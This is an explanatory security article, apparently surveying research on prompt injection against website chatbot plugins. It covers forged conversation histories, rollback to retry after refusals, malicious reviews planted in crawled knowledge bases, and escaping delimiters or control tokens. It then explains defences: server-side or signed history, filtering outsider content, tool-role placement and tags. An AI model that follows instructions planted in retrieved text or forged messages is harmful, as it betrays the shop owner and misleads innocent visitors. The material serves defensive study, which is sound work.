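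Prompt extraction does harm only if the prompt contains something worth hiding. Most of the extracted prompts were close to public templates, with additions such as the chatbot's name or the business's address. Extraction does much more harm if the owner has included a password or the largest discount staff may offer. Owners can avoid this by keeping such details out of the prompt, which also helps if some other attack reveals it. Four plugins (P7, P8, P16 and P17) exposed the system prompt to visitors in plain text anyway, although P7 quickly corrected this.

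Letting visitors control the conversation history is most dangerous when the chatbot can use tools. Donald warned that the bigger risk at Eurostar would come once the chatbot could handle personal data or account details. Before adding order lookups to a harmless chatbot, an owner should check that visitors can't alter the history.

### Keeping the history on the server

The simplest fix is to stop accepting history from the browser. The browser sends only a session identifier and the new question. The server finds the stored conversation and adds the question to it, always in the user role, even if the request specifies another. It then puts the owner's system prompt in front, calls the model and stores the reply. A visitor can still tamper with the request, but can only add text in the user role.

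With this design, a visitor who can guess another's session identifier, or choose their own as visitors could at Eurostar, may be able to read or continue someone else's conversation. That would be worse than the original fault, which mostly affects the attacker's own chat. The server should therefore generate long random identifiers and check that each one belongs to the browser using it. Developers also need to stop the server from accepting full histories sent by outdated copies of the chat window, because an attacker could send one the same way.

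*Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think* (2025), by Russinovich and Salem of Microsoft, recommends server-side history but warns that storing every user's chats could be expensive. The expense matters for a service with hundreds of millions of users but is small for most websites. At 21 KB of text each, 10,000 conversations take up about 210 MB. Many plugins already store conversations so that site owners can read them in the dashboard. For these plugins, the extra work is mainly retrieving the right conversation quickly and deleting old ones on time.

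A trustworthy copy is also useful in a dispute. *VCT* (Xing, Li et al., 2026), a design for verifiable chatbot transcripts, describes court cases in which the parties have submitted chatbot conversations as evidence. If a customer says that the stove shop's chatbot promised a refund, a plugin that relies on the browser's copy can't show whether the model or the customer wrote the promise.

### Keeping the history with the model provider

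A plugin can also let the company that runs the model store the conversation history. Kaya and colleagues suggested OpenAI's Threads for this, but according to OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide*, Threads stopped working on 26 August 2026, along with the rest of the Assistants API. Their replacement is the Conversations API, which plugins use with the Responses API. A conversation can store tool calls and their results as well as messages.

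Developers can no longer retrieve messages from old threads, so a plugin that kept no copy of its own has lost them. Anyone rebuilding a history in the new system should use messages stored on a server, because importing the browser's copy would make any forged messages in it part of the official record.

Storing the history with the provider does not make long chats cheaper. OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input on every turn, even when the plugin sends only a reference to the previous response. OpenAI keeps individual responses for 30 days by default, but that limit does not apply to items in a conversation, so if a plugin's developer promises to delete chats after a month, the plugin has to delete them itself.

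The plugin's server must still control what goes into the conversation. It should keep its own record of which conversation belongs to which visitor and add the visitor's text only in the user role. If it forwards whole messages from the browser, a visitor can add a forged system message to a history that is otherwise secure.

### Signing the history

If the plugin has to leave the history in the browser, its server can attach proof that each message is genuine. Kaya and colleagues recommend signatures made with a secret that stays on the server. Russinovich and Salem consider signing easier to scale than storing every conversation. P12 could not use signatures because it had no server between the browser and OpenAI to check them.

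Since the same server creates and checks the signatures, it can use a message authentication code (MAC). This is a short value, here called a tag, that nobody can compute without the secret key. The tag for message i is

tᵢ = MACₖ(s, i, rᵢ, mᵢ, tᵢ₋₁)

where k is the secret key, s is the session identifier, i is the message's position, rᵢ is its role, mᵢ is its content and tᵢ₋₁ is the tag of the message before it. The first message uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous tag. The server must also encode the fields so that it is always clear where one ends and the next begins.

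Suppose the chatbot has answered the stove shop visitor's question about wind. The browser now holds five messages: the greeting, the question about winter trips, the recommendation, the question about wind and the answer. It doesn't hold the system prompt, because the server adds that to each request and never needs to send it to the browser.

When the visitor asks a third question, the browser sends the five earlier messages, their tags and the new text. The server takes the session identifier from its own records and recomputes every tag, starting with the greeting. If any tag doesn't match, it rejects the request. Otherwise, it labels the new text as a user message in position 6 and calls the model. It then returns the reply in position 7 with tags for both new messages. The server must never create a tag for a role that the browser has chosen, because a forged message would then pass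 the check.

| What the visitor does | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Changes the stove named in message 3 | Fails: the content doesn't match the tag |
| Relabels message 2 from user to system | Fails: the role doesn't match the tag |
| Swaps messages 2 and 3 | Fails: the positions and previous tags are wrong |
| Deletes message 2 | Fails: message 3 has the wrong position and previous tag |
| Inserts a reply from another chat | Fails: the session identifier is different |
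| Writes a new assistant message | Fails: the visitor can't compute its tag |
| Deletes messages 4 and 5 | Passes: messages 1 to 3 are unchanged and their tags are valid |

The server has to check the whole chain. If it repeated Eurostar's mistake and checked only the last tag, using a previous tag supplied by the browser, an attacker could edit an early message and leave its old tag in place.

The tags add little processing time or storage. Xing and colleagues similarly link each question and answer to the one before, and add further layers of signatures for whole accounts. Their prototype's main operations took from under a millisecond to a few milliseconds. The security data added 0.9% to the storage needed for 21 KB of text.

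### Returning to an older conversation

As the last row of the table shows, a signature alone proves that the server once approved a conversation, but not that it is the latest version. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), a paper on cloud applications, describes attacks that exploit this gap as reintroducing data that is authentic but out of date. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) likewise points out that a signed snapshot of an AI agent's past state does not establish that the state is current.

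*ElephantAgent* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the problem on an agent that submits code to outside reviewers. The agent's stored notes had once approved a reviewer, and a later version withdrew that approval for confidential work. The attacker restored the older notes. Because these notes were genuine, a defence that signed each entry failed in all ten trials, and the agent sent the confidential code to that reviewer. The paper's own system checked the notes against a record kept outside the agent's computer and stopped all ten attempts.

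In an ordinary shop chat, going back a few messages is usually harmless, and visitors can always start again. But it also gives an attacker unlimited retries. After the chatbot refuses a request, the attacker can remove the refusal, go back to the most promising point and try different wording. The problem is more serious if the plugin relies on the conversation to track facts, such as whether a customer has already used a discount code, because the customer could go back to a point before using it. The shop's own database should hold these facts, however the plugin handles the chat.

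The server can detect a return to an older version of the conversation by storing the latest position for each session. In the example, the history should contain five messages, so the server would reject one with three. It should update the stored position in one indivisible step before calling the model, so that two simultaneous requests can't both continue from the same place. If visitors can regenerate an answer, two different replies may have the same position, so the server should also store the latest tag. Each tag depends on the one before it, so the latest tag identifies the entire conversation.

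A plugin that does this needs some server storage, though only a few dozen bytes per session. Its developers have to maintain a session database as well as a secret key, and many small developers may then find it simpler to store the messages too. Signing makes more sense for a service that has a very large number of conversations or has promised not to keep visitors' text.

### Plugins that need to change messages

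The developer of P2, the second most widely used plugin in the study, acknowledged the flaw but did not fix it. The developer told Kaya and colleagues that "some plugin workflows rely on the ability to modify messages" and called it a delicate balance. P2 now logs a warning when it detects a forged message, but it was still vulnerable when Kaya and colleagues published their results.

The concern is reasonable, since a sudden ban on edited messages could break websites that depend on them. Kaya and colleagues do not say which workflows P2 had in mind. A visitor may want to correct a question or ask for another answer, and a site's own code may add details about the page the visitor is reading.

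None of these requires the browser to be able to rewrite the chatbot's past replies. Xing and colleagues handle edited questions and regenerated answers by starting a new branch at the earlier point and leaving the original intact. A plugin could do the same by letting the browser request a specific change, which the server then makes and signs. Details about the current page could come from the server, or be sent in a role with no more authority than the visitor's. Site-specific code that runs in the browser and edits old messages freely would have to move to the server, which may be the main drawback for P2.

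A logged warning relies on the owner to read the log, understand the message and act after the model has already replied. P2 could instead reject unsigned history by default and let the few sites that need the old behaviour turn it on, with a clear statement of the risk.

### What a history check catches and misses

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) tested history checks directly in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*. After each turn, their software computes a digest, a fixed-length fingerprint of the stored conversation. Before the next call to the model, it computes the digest again and, if the two differ, restores the last good version of the conversation. They ran 15-turn conversations and altered the stored history at the fifth turn.

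The check caught all 126 alterations in sessions with Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite and all 126 with GPT-5.4 Mini, and it raised no false alarms in 600 clean sessions. Perfect scores are expected, because changing even one character changes the digest and the check doesn't use the model. The result mainly confirms that the software worked. Four common defences that look for or guard against suspicious text caught only 10% of the cases of altered history and flagged 35 to 50% of harmless sessions.

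When the attacker altered the history and replaced the stored digest with a matching one, the digest check missed all 20 attempts. Anyone can compute an ordinary digest, so sending one to the browser alongside the conversation gives the plugin no protection. The plugin must either keep the digest on the server or compute it with a secret key, as the signed design does.

How much the check slows replies is less clear. With the check, the median turn took 11.6% longer on Gemini, or roughly half a second, and 13.8% longer on a second model, GLM-4.5-Air. Both increases missed the researchers' target of less than 5%. But the hashing itself took microseconds, and the runs with and without the check were separate calls to online models, so ordinary variation in the providers' response times seems a more likely explanation than the check.

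The check also missed all 20 attacks that arrived in the visitor's current message. It was not designed to catch them, since a typed attack doesn't alter the stored history. A server that stores or signs every message will also preserve a typed attack, along with any bad answer it produces. A visitor can also paste an invented conversation into the question box. The model will receive it in the user role, but Ye and colleagues' work on role confusion suggests that the conversation's style may still mislead some models.

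In Giovanny and colleagues' tests without defences, an explicit instruction typed in the current message made Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite accept a false claim 94% of the time, while false claims planted in the history worked at most 3.6% of the time. These tests measured whether the model accepted false statements rather than whether it disobeyed a shop owner, so they don't contradict the Santa Barbara results, in which forging the history worked clearly better than typed attacks against hardened prompts.

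Giovanny and colleagues also tried two filters that were designed for typed instructions and use information about where text came from. The filters cut acceptance of the false claim to 1.2% or less without disturbing harmless conversations. When the researchers restated the claim as an accepted fact, without the brackets and phrases that the filters detect, Gemini accepted it about 48 to 50% of the time with the filters and 49% without them.

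## Separating the site's own text from text written by outsiders

Storing or signing the history protects the conversation, but a planted review reaches the model through the knowledge base. The surest defence is to keep the review out of the knowledge base, which requires the plugin to identify it as customer-written. Most plugins discard the information needed to do this when they read the page.

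### What the crawler throws away

The stove's product page is a tree of HTML elements, with the specifications in one container and the reviews in another. Each review has an author, a date and a star rating. Visitors can tell at a glance which text is the shop's and which is the customers'.

Once the crawler has stripped out this structure, the page becomes continuous text in which a sentence about wind could come from the shop or from a stranger. No later step can reliably determine who wrote it. A model could guess from the writing style, but an attacker can imitate the shop's style.

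Outsider content is text on a website that the site's owner did not write, such as reviews and comments. In local tests by Kaya and colleagues, the crawlers of 15 of the 17 plugins, all but P14 and P15, consistently collected it. Because many crawlers return on a schedule, an attacker only has to post a review and wait for the next crawl. P2 can also copy the visitor's current page, so a planted review takes effect as soon as the page displays it, but only for people who open the chat on that page.

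Crawlers may also pick up text that no visitor can see. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden. Text extractors read the HTML without applying the page's styling, so they extract white text on a white background like any other text. Two of the hidden instructions, in an HTML comment and an image description, never reached the model. The other three reached it as ordinary page text, along with the visible one. A site owner who checks guest posts in a browser could miss text that the crawler collects.

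### The audit of 100 shops

To see whether real chatbots were taking in text written by outsiders, Kaya and colleagues randomly selected 100 online shops with working P1 chatbots. Of these shops, 41 let customers submit reviews or comments, and 36 displayed them on product pages. The researchers asked the chatbots at those 36 shops about the reviews, for example why a particular customer had complained about a product. Thirteen chatbots replied with specific details from the reviews.

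A result of 13% from a sample of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 21%. The chatbot websites in the study included roughly 1,100 shops, so that range would mean 90 to 230 exposed shops. This estimate is rough because it assumes that shops using other plugins resemble those using P1.

Kaya and colleagues think they undercounted. They asked each chatbot no more than five questions, and several chatbots refused to discuss specific customers, so the audit couldn't establish whether those chatbots had reviews in their knowledge bases. But the figure for reviews could be at most 36%, even if all 36 shops that displayed reviews had passed them to their chatbots. The audit also left out other routes for outsiders' text, including contact forms, social media feeds, community wikis, guest blog posts and support threads, and nobody knows how much these would add.

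The audit measured the chatbots' exposure to text written by outsiders, but it did not measure attacks. The researchers posted nothing on the sites, and the 13 chatbots were repeating reviews that customers had already written.

Owners can run a more direct test on their own shops. They can post a review with a harmless invented detail, such as a peppermint smell on the stove's case, wait for the next crawl and ask the chatbot what the case smells like. They should then delete the review and ask again after the following crawl, because some plugins may add new text without removing the old.

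### How planted text reaches innocent visitors

A planted review can reach every visitor who asks a matching question, and deleting it from the product page doesn't help until the plugin also replaces its stored copy.

The owner may not know which review to delete. Only P7 and P11 show the retrieved passages in their dashboards, and a few other plugins leave them in the model provider's logs, which the owner may be able to read. With the rest, the owner sees an ordinary question and a strange answer, but not the retrieved passages that would connect them.

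For planted text to have any effect, the plugin first has to retrieve it. The usual method turns the visitor's question Q and each stored text T into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives each text a score:

S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here f and g are the encoders that produce the embeddings, and Sim measures how close two embeddings are. The plugin adds the k texts with the highest scores to the model's input.

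In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived two conditions for a planted text to succeed. It must be among the k texts retrieved for the question (the retrieval condition), and it must make the model give the attacker's answer (the generation condition). They wrote texts with one part for each condition and added five per target question to a database of 2,681,468 texts. On one set of questions, the model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, although the attack was made without access to the database's existing texts, the retriever or the model.

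Their planted texts contained false statements rather than instructions, so a filter that looks for instructions could miss them. Paraphrasing and a check for unnatural wording were not enough to stop them. Kaya and colleagues argue that scheduled crawling makes this kind of attack practical against website chatbots, because anyone who can post a review can add to the knowledge base.

Researchers have since disagreed about how well such attacks work in realistic systems. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that needs one crafted text per question. The simpler version worked for the target question and direct paraphrases, but not for other questions on the same subject. A second version therefore used a language model to write text intended to work for a wider range of questions.

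*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that earlier work mainly optimised the first search, whereas planted text in a real system must also survive being cut into fragments and reordered by a reranker, a slower, more accurate model. According to *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026), adding a reranker significantly reduced the success of existing attacks but is not a sufficient defence. In *Semantic Chameleon*'s (2026) experiments, combining keyword search with embeddings blocked every attack that used a pair of computer-optimised documents. *Confundo* (2026), however, argues that existing attack methods fail to capture the true risk under realistic conditions.

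These defences probably offer a shop little protection from a planted review. They judge relevance and work best against text written specifically to match a question. A review of the stove is relevant because it names and discusses the stove, and it is often in the same fragment as the stove's specifications. A shop also has far fewer texts than the millions in Zou and colleagues' database, so there is less genuine material to compete with the review.

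### Injected text on the live web

An exposed chatbot is compromised only if someone plants malicious text for it to read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports the largest public count of such injections so far. The team searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They then checked the 27,860 matches, partly in groups, to remove tutorials and articles on the subject. This left 12,075 real injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

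They also sorted the injections by who had put them there. A host is roughly one website.

| Who added the text | Injections | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| People supplying content such as job adverts | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users writing comments or posts | 220 | 127 | 81 |

The planted review belongs in the last row, which accounts for only 1.8% of the injections but 28% of the affected hosts. Operators can put the same text on thousands of pages, so counting injections understates the problem of user comments. Even so, 81 hosts is a tiny fraction of the 24.8 million searched. More than half of the operators' injections were in HTTP headers, which accompany a page but aren't part of its text, so a crawler that keeps only page text would miss them.

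Most of these injections had targets other than shop chatbots. Khodayari and colleagues classified 15,387 injections by purpose, some under more than one heading, after adding results from two search engines for internet-connected servers. The largest group, 8,894, was meant to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce nonsense. Another 4,093 were meant to stop AI companies from reusing personal or copyrighted material, 3,096 to reveal whether a visitor was a bot, and 1,521 to manipulate reputations, including 1,040 that promoted content or products. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets or system prompts, and customer-support chatbots were among their main targets.

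Some injections last a long time. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. This figure overstates how long a typical injection lasts, because the researchers started only with injections that were still online. When they revisited the injections in the pages' HTML elements in January 2026, about 34% had gone, for reasons such as expired listings and edited pages.

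Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 different injections from the web by having 13 models summarise the pages containing them, with each page in four formats. The models followed 3.9% of the injections when given plain text, 1.1% when given HTML or a structured snapshot of the page, and 0.2% when given the server's complete response. The small models followed 8% when given plain text.

These results matter for chatbot plugins because their crawlers produce plain text. HTML preserves clues that a passage is hidden or out of place, and removing them makes an injected instruction look like part of the page. Some HTML runs failed because the page was too long for the model, but this doesn't explain the difference. Excluding the 20.3% of HTML runs that ended in errors raises the success rate only to about 1.4%. In six runs, the model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway.

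The 3.9% success rate doesn't predict how often attacks on a shop's chatbot would succeed. Many of the injections were jokes or protests aimed at crawlers in general, and an attacker who targets a particular chatbot could succeed more often. The models also only had to summarise a page, without following a shop owner's rules. The count of injections is a minimum, because a search for known phrases misses disguised attacks and many in languages other than English.

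More serious attempts have appeared. Google found promotional injections that seemed to come from an automated search-optimisation product, which would let a business plant them with little effort. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described a scam advertisement with 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it, but knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed ad checker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler, one posing as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service. Both campaigns used the attackers' own sites, so they are poor evidence of how often someone posts a malicious review on somebody else's shop.

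### Finding outsider content with UGCBuster

Kaya and colleagues built a prototype called UGCBuster (for "user-generated content") that identifies outsider content before the plugin discards the page's structure. It relies on the fact that websites usually keep such content in particular HTML containers. On the stove's page, the text might have these paths through the HTML tree:

| Path | Text found there | Outsider content? |
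|---|---|---|
| page > product > description | Burn time, weight and fuel type | No |
| page > product > reviews > review > author | Customers' names | Yes |
| page > product > reviews > review > date | Dates | Yes |
| page > product > reviews > review > text | Customers' opinions | Yes |

UGCBuster first groups the site's text by path, so that all the review texts are together. It then prompts a language model to check each group for signs of outsider content, such as usernames, timestamps, comments, or questions and answers. It replaces the flagged paths with the highest container they share, here "reviews", and merges any containers that overlap. The output lists these containers with a confidence score, the evidence and sample text. The plugin can then leave them out of the knowledge base, hold them for the owner to check, or include them with stricter formatting.

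Working with whole containers catches parts of a review that the model might not recognise on their own, such as a one-word title. It also makes the method harder to evade, because customers usually can't choose where their text appears on the page.

The researchers tested UGCBuster on three pages from each of ten real shops, some with irregular or outdated HTML. In their own manual check, it found the right containers every time, with one false positive, at an average cost of about $0.05 a page. A false positive deprives the chatbot of some useful text, while a missed container lets outsiders write to the knowledge base, so the lack of misses matters more. But ten shops are too few to establish a low failure rate. A tool that failed on one shop in five would still have about an 11% chance of handling ten shops without a miss.

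The test also did not include any attempts to fool the tool. The conference's reviewers noted that it "remains unclear" how secure the study's proposed defences are against strong adaptive attacks. UGCBuster's model reads the outsider content, so a review could contain instructions meant for that model. Grouping should limit the damage where there are many reviews, but on a new shop's site a planted review may be the only text in its group.

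The cost is small for a small shop. Checking the 35 water-bottle pages from the laboratory tests would cost about $1.75, but a shop with 5,000 pages would pay $250 for each full crawl. Pages built from the same template share the same paths, so a plugin could check a few examples and reuse the result. It would then need to detect when a redesign moves or renames the reviews container. Leaving out any unfamiliar path until the tool has checked it would keep the reviews out after a redesign.

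### Recording authorship from the site's database

UGCBuster has to infer from the finished page which text outsiders wrote, although the website's database often already separates it. WordPress stores pages and posts in one database table and comments in another, and WooCommerce, its widely used shop extension, stores product reviews as comments. WordPress combines them only when it builds a page for visitors. A plugin that reads the database instead of the finished page can include product descriptions and leave out reviews without using a model to classify them.

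*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping authorship as metadata when preparing text for retrieval, along with headings and timestamps. For the stove shop, each fragment would carry the identifier of its database record, the account that wrote it and the date. The plugin would have to start a new fragment whenever the author changes, since a single author label would be wrong for part of a fragment that mixes a specification with a review. When the owner deletes a review, the plugin can use the identifier to delete that review's fragments immediately. If the plugin also logs which fragments it retrieves, the owner can trace a strange answer to the review behind it.

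Kaya and colleagues mention a more general technique, taint analysis, which tracks where outside input ends up in a program. They doubt plugin developers have the expertise to use it. Reading a separate comments table is much simpler, but it covers only text the website itself stores as comments.

The main obstacle is access to the website's database. WordPress plugins can read it because they run on the website's own server. General-purpose plugins, including P1, access the site from outside, so they would need the owner or the website's software to send them a feed of pages without the reviews. UGCBuster needs only the HTML, so it suits these plugins better.

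Neither method covers every kind of outsider content. The table shows what to expect from how each works, rather than from tests.

| Text on the site | Database records | UGCBuster |
|---|---|---|
| Review stored by the shop | Identify it | Should find it |
| Review loaded from an outside service | Have no record of it | Should find it if it is in the HTML |
| Guest blog post | Identify it if the guest has a separate account | May mistake it for the owner's article |
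| Manufacturer's description pasted in by the owner | Attribute it to the owner | Likely to treat it as the owner's |
| Customer's email quoted on a product page | Attribute it to the owner | May miss it |

In the last two cases, the owner at least had a chance to read the text before publishing it. Guest posts and outside review services deserve more attention from an auditor, because their text can get past one or both methods without the owner reading it. A WordPress shop could handle most of the cases in the table by using the database first, then UGCBuster on whatever the database can't account for.

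Leaving out all the reviews removes useful information. The stove's specifications may not cover wind, and a customer who has used it on a mountain may have the best answer to the visitor's question. The shop could keep the average star rating, which can't contain an instruction, or include only reviews that staff have read and approved as plain text. Approval can stop obvious instructions but not a believable false claim, such as a wrong burn time. A shop that includes unapproved reviews can still use the authorship labels to send them to the model as tool output, separately from its own text.

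## Adding retrieved text to the model's input

Some content from outsiders will get past even a careful filter, and most plugins have no filter. Whether the model follows instructions in a planted review depends partly on where the plugin puts retrieved text in the message list. Kaya and colleagues tested five placements and found that the fewest plugins used the safest one.

### Five ways to insert a passage

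A plugin can append retrieved passages to the system prompt or send them as a separate message in the system, assistant, user or tool role. The table compares appending them with sending them in the tool role when a visitor to the stove shop opens the chat and asks about a stove.

| Position | Appended to the system prompt | Sent as a tool message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System role: the owner's instructions, then the stove's specifications and a review | System role: the owner's instructions |
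| 2 | Assistant role: the greeting | Assistant role: the greeting |
| 3 | User role: the visitor's question | User role: the visitor's question |
| 4 | | Assistant role: a request to search the knowledge base |
| 5 | | Tool role: the specifications and the review |

In the appended version, no role tag separates the owner's instructions from the review. In the tool version, the model can write the search request in position 4. If the plugin searches before every answer, it can write the request itself, just as it supplies the greeting. The other three versions put the passages after the visitor's question, as a separate system, assistant or user message.

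P2, P10, P12 and probably P1 append the retrieved text to the system prompt. Kaya and colleagues suggest the developers may want to keep the system prompt up to date with the conversation and make sure the model uses the passages.

### What the 15 plugins did

Seven of the 15 plugins that add scraped text to the model's input put it in the system role. Those seven account for about three quarters of the chatbot websites in the April 2025 count.

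| Role given to retrieved text | Plugins | Websites, April 2025 | Plugins with readable logs | Plugins tested by questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 7 | about 12,900 | 3 | 4 |
| Assistant | 4 | about 2,800 | 0 | 4 |
| User | 3 | about 1,100 | 2 | 1 |
| Tool | 1 | about 560 | 1 | 0 |

P8, the only plugin that used the tool role, relies on OpenAI's own retrieval tool, so its developer may never have had to choose a role.

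For six plugins, the researchers could read the role of the message containing the retrieved text in OpenAI's request logs. The other nine were commercial services with private logs, so the researchers entered a system prompt in a test chatbot's dashboard, telling the model to answer questions about its messages. They asked the chatbot about a product to trigger retrieval, then asked which role had sent the message containing a particular excerpt from the product page. They did this for five products and took the majority answer.

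Kaya and colleagues report that questioning the model gave the correct role in their tests whenever the model cooperated, but they don't report how many tests they ran. Questioning also relies on the model to identify roles correctly, and Ye and colleagues found that models often judge a role by the style of the text. A model could mistake a product description in a friendly sales voice for the assistant's text, and all four findings of the assistant role came from questioning. The broader finding about plugins not using the tool role doesn't depend on questioning, because five of the six plugins with readable logs also failed to use it.

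Questioning the model reveals the retrieved text's role but not whether the plugin appended the text or sent it separately, so the researchers say only that P1 "likely" appends it. Site owners who use a commercial plugin can question a private test copy of their chatbot in the same way, but a written answer from the plugin company would be better evidence.

### One planted comment and an innocent question

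To measure how much the choice matters, Kaya and colleagues loaded the water-bottle shop's 35 product pages into their simulated chatbot and added a malicious comment to one of them. The comment began with the product's name, so that retrieval would find it, and included an instruction to search the web for a rival brand. An innocent visitor then asked about the product. The researchers counted the attack as successful only if the chatbot searched for the rival and showed links from the results.

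They ran this on the same 11 models and three system prompts as the history-forging tests, with and without enclosing tags, which are plain-text labels that mark where the retrieved text starts and ends. Each combination was run ten times, for a total of 2,940 runs. The table gives the average number of successful attacks in ten runs for two of the prompts. The third prompt, which also banned programming, gave similar results.

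| Where the retrieved text went | Insecure prompt, no tags | Insecure prompt, tags | Hardened prompt, no tags | Hardened prompt, tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appended to the system prompt | 4.1 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Separate system message (OpenAI models only) | 3.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Assistant message | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| User message | 3.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Tool message | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

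With the insecure prompt and no tags, Claude Sonnet 4 searched for the rival in nine of ten runs when the text was in the system prompt and in one of ten when it was in a tool message. A gap that large would occur by chance about once in a thousand experiments.

Only OpenAI's models accepted a separate system message, so they give the fairest comparison of all five methods. Across all prompts, with and without tags, the attack succeeded in 27% of runs when the retrieved text was added as a user message, 22% with appended text, 17% with a separate system message, 11% with an assistant message and 5% with a tool message.

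The result for the user role is surprising, because the instruction hierarchy ranks it below the system role. A likely reason is that a shop's visitors are allowed to ask for a web search. If the plugin puts a review in a user message after the visitor's question, the review looks like the visitor's next request, so there is no conflict for the model to resolve. Auditors should therefore treat retrieved text in the user role as seriously as retrieved text in the system role, at least where the chatbot has tools that visitors may use.

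These rates could be higher with other attacks. The researchers drafted five versions of the comment and kept the most effective, but they didn't adapt it to each defence. In a smaller test with other wordings, a blunt instruction sometimes worked about four times as often as the style they had used.

### Why appended text misled some of the stronger models

When the plugin appended text to the system prompt, six of the models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, did not fail in any of 360 runs. The other five failed in 221 of 300 runs.

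| Model | Failures in 60 runs, appended text | Failures in 60 runs, tool message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 52 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48 | 31 |

Kaya and colleagues attribute this to newer models being better at following additional instructions in a system prompt. This ability also helps shop owners who write long, detailed rules. But when a plugin appends a review to those rules, a model that is better at following instructions is more likely to treat the review as another rule.

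This explanation fits most of the results, but not those for GPT-4.1 mini. It belongs to the same generation as GPT-4.1 but never failed with appended text, although it often failed when the same text arrived in a separate system message. Comparing appended text with tool messages changes the text's position as well as its role, since appended text comes before the visitor's question and a tool message comes after it. Comparing separate system messages with tool messages largely removes the difference in position. Without tags, the attack succeeded on OpenAI's models in 43 of 150 runs with a system message and 13 of 150 with a tool message, so the role matters independently of position.

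An owner who upgrades to a better model could therefore make the chatbot less safe if the plugin appends retrieved text.

### Enclosing tags and the research behind them

Enclosing the retrieved text in tags halved the attack's success rate on OpenAI's models, from 22% of runs to 11%, but made almost no difference on Anthropic's. On Google's models, the success rate rose from 43% to 53%. Nearly all of that rise came from runs that put the retrieved text in the assistant role. With the other roles, the attack succeeded on Gemini in 50% of runs without tags and 51% with them.

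Kaya and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained its models to ignore commands inside fields that look like data. If so, the tags work because of that training, and a model without it would treat them as ordinary punctuation.

Structured queries rely on this kind of training. *StruQ* (2024) introduced a front end that takes the developer's prompt and the outside data separately and joins them in a fixed format. Special delimiters, which are not allowed in the data, mark the boundary. A modified form of instruction tuning then teaches the model to follow only the instructions in the prompt part. The resulting models resisted a wide range of human-written attacks, and resisted computer-optimised ones better than before, with little loss of usefulness.

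*SecAlign* (2024) kept the delimiters and changed the training. Each training example has three parts: an input with an injected instruction, a reply to the real instruction, and a reply to the injected one. At the stove shop, the first reply would answer the visitor's question and the second would follow the instruction in the review. Training makes the model prefer the first reply. Software can generate the examples without human labelling because the first reply is always the correct one. The developers later used an improved version of the method to build this defence into an open 70-billion-parameter model.

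*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports that SecAlign cuts the success of strong optimised attacks to almost zero, but presents attacks designed around the models' architecture that break such defences. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) argues that this type of training teaches models to react to superficial features of an attack. Other researchers have tried to separate instructions from data deeper in the model. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on a defence for systems that screen job applications, describes one approach that encodes the privilege level in the model's internal representation of the text and another that builds the separation into the architecture.

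Plugin developers can use very little of this directly, because they can't retrain GPT or Claude. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) makes this point about StruQ, which needs a modified interface as well as a retrained model. Kaya and colleagues don't expect plugin developers to adopt stronger defences, given the engineering work and API costs. Most developers can only add the tags and hope that the provider has supplied the training. Tags add almost no work or expense, so they are still worth using, provided the developer tests them on each model the plugin offers.

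### Role markers inside the retrieved text

Any boundary made of text fails if the data can contain the same text. If the plugin encloses a review in tags and the review includes a copy of the closing tag, the rest of the review appears to be outside the data. The plugin must remove or alter every copy of its own tags before it inserts a passage. It has to repeat the removal until nothing changes, because deleting one copy can join the text on either side into another. It can also generate a random tag name for each request, which a reviewer cannot predict.

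*Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) examines whether ordinary web escaping stops inserted text from imitating the markers that separate parts of a prompt. It studies Handlebars, a popular template-filling tool that escapes HTML by default. This escaping changes angle brackets and a few other characters, so it alters markers built from angle brackets but leaves those built from square brackets or ordinary words unchanged.

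The problem is more serious with the provider's own role tags. Each tag is a special token that also has a written form, and a tokenizer (the software that converts text into tokens) may turn that written form into the real token. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) checked 256 popular open-weight chat models. Every tokenizer the researchers could analyse converted at least one such string in a message's content into a real control token. All of them had a setting meant to prevent this, but 56.6% remained vulnerable with it switched on, because it protects only tokens the model's publisher has marked as special.

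The unprotected tokens are mostly those that open and close tool calls, tool results and the model's private reasoning. A review containing the marker that closes a tool result could escape from the tool message, even if the plugin had chosen the right role. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) found the same gap among the 400 most-downloaded chat models, and four of them also left a role marker unprotected.

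Both surveys covered open-weight models, which anyone can download, so their figures apply to plugins that run or rent such models rather than to OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's own services. A developer can check for the fault by writing a marker as text in a test message, encoding the message, and looking for the marker's token ID in the result.

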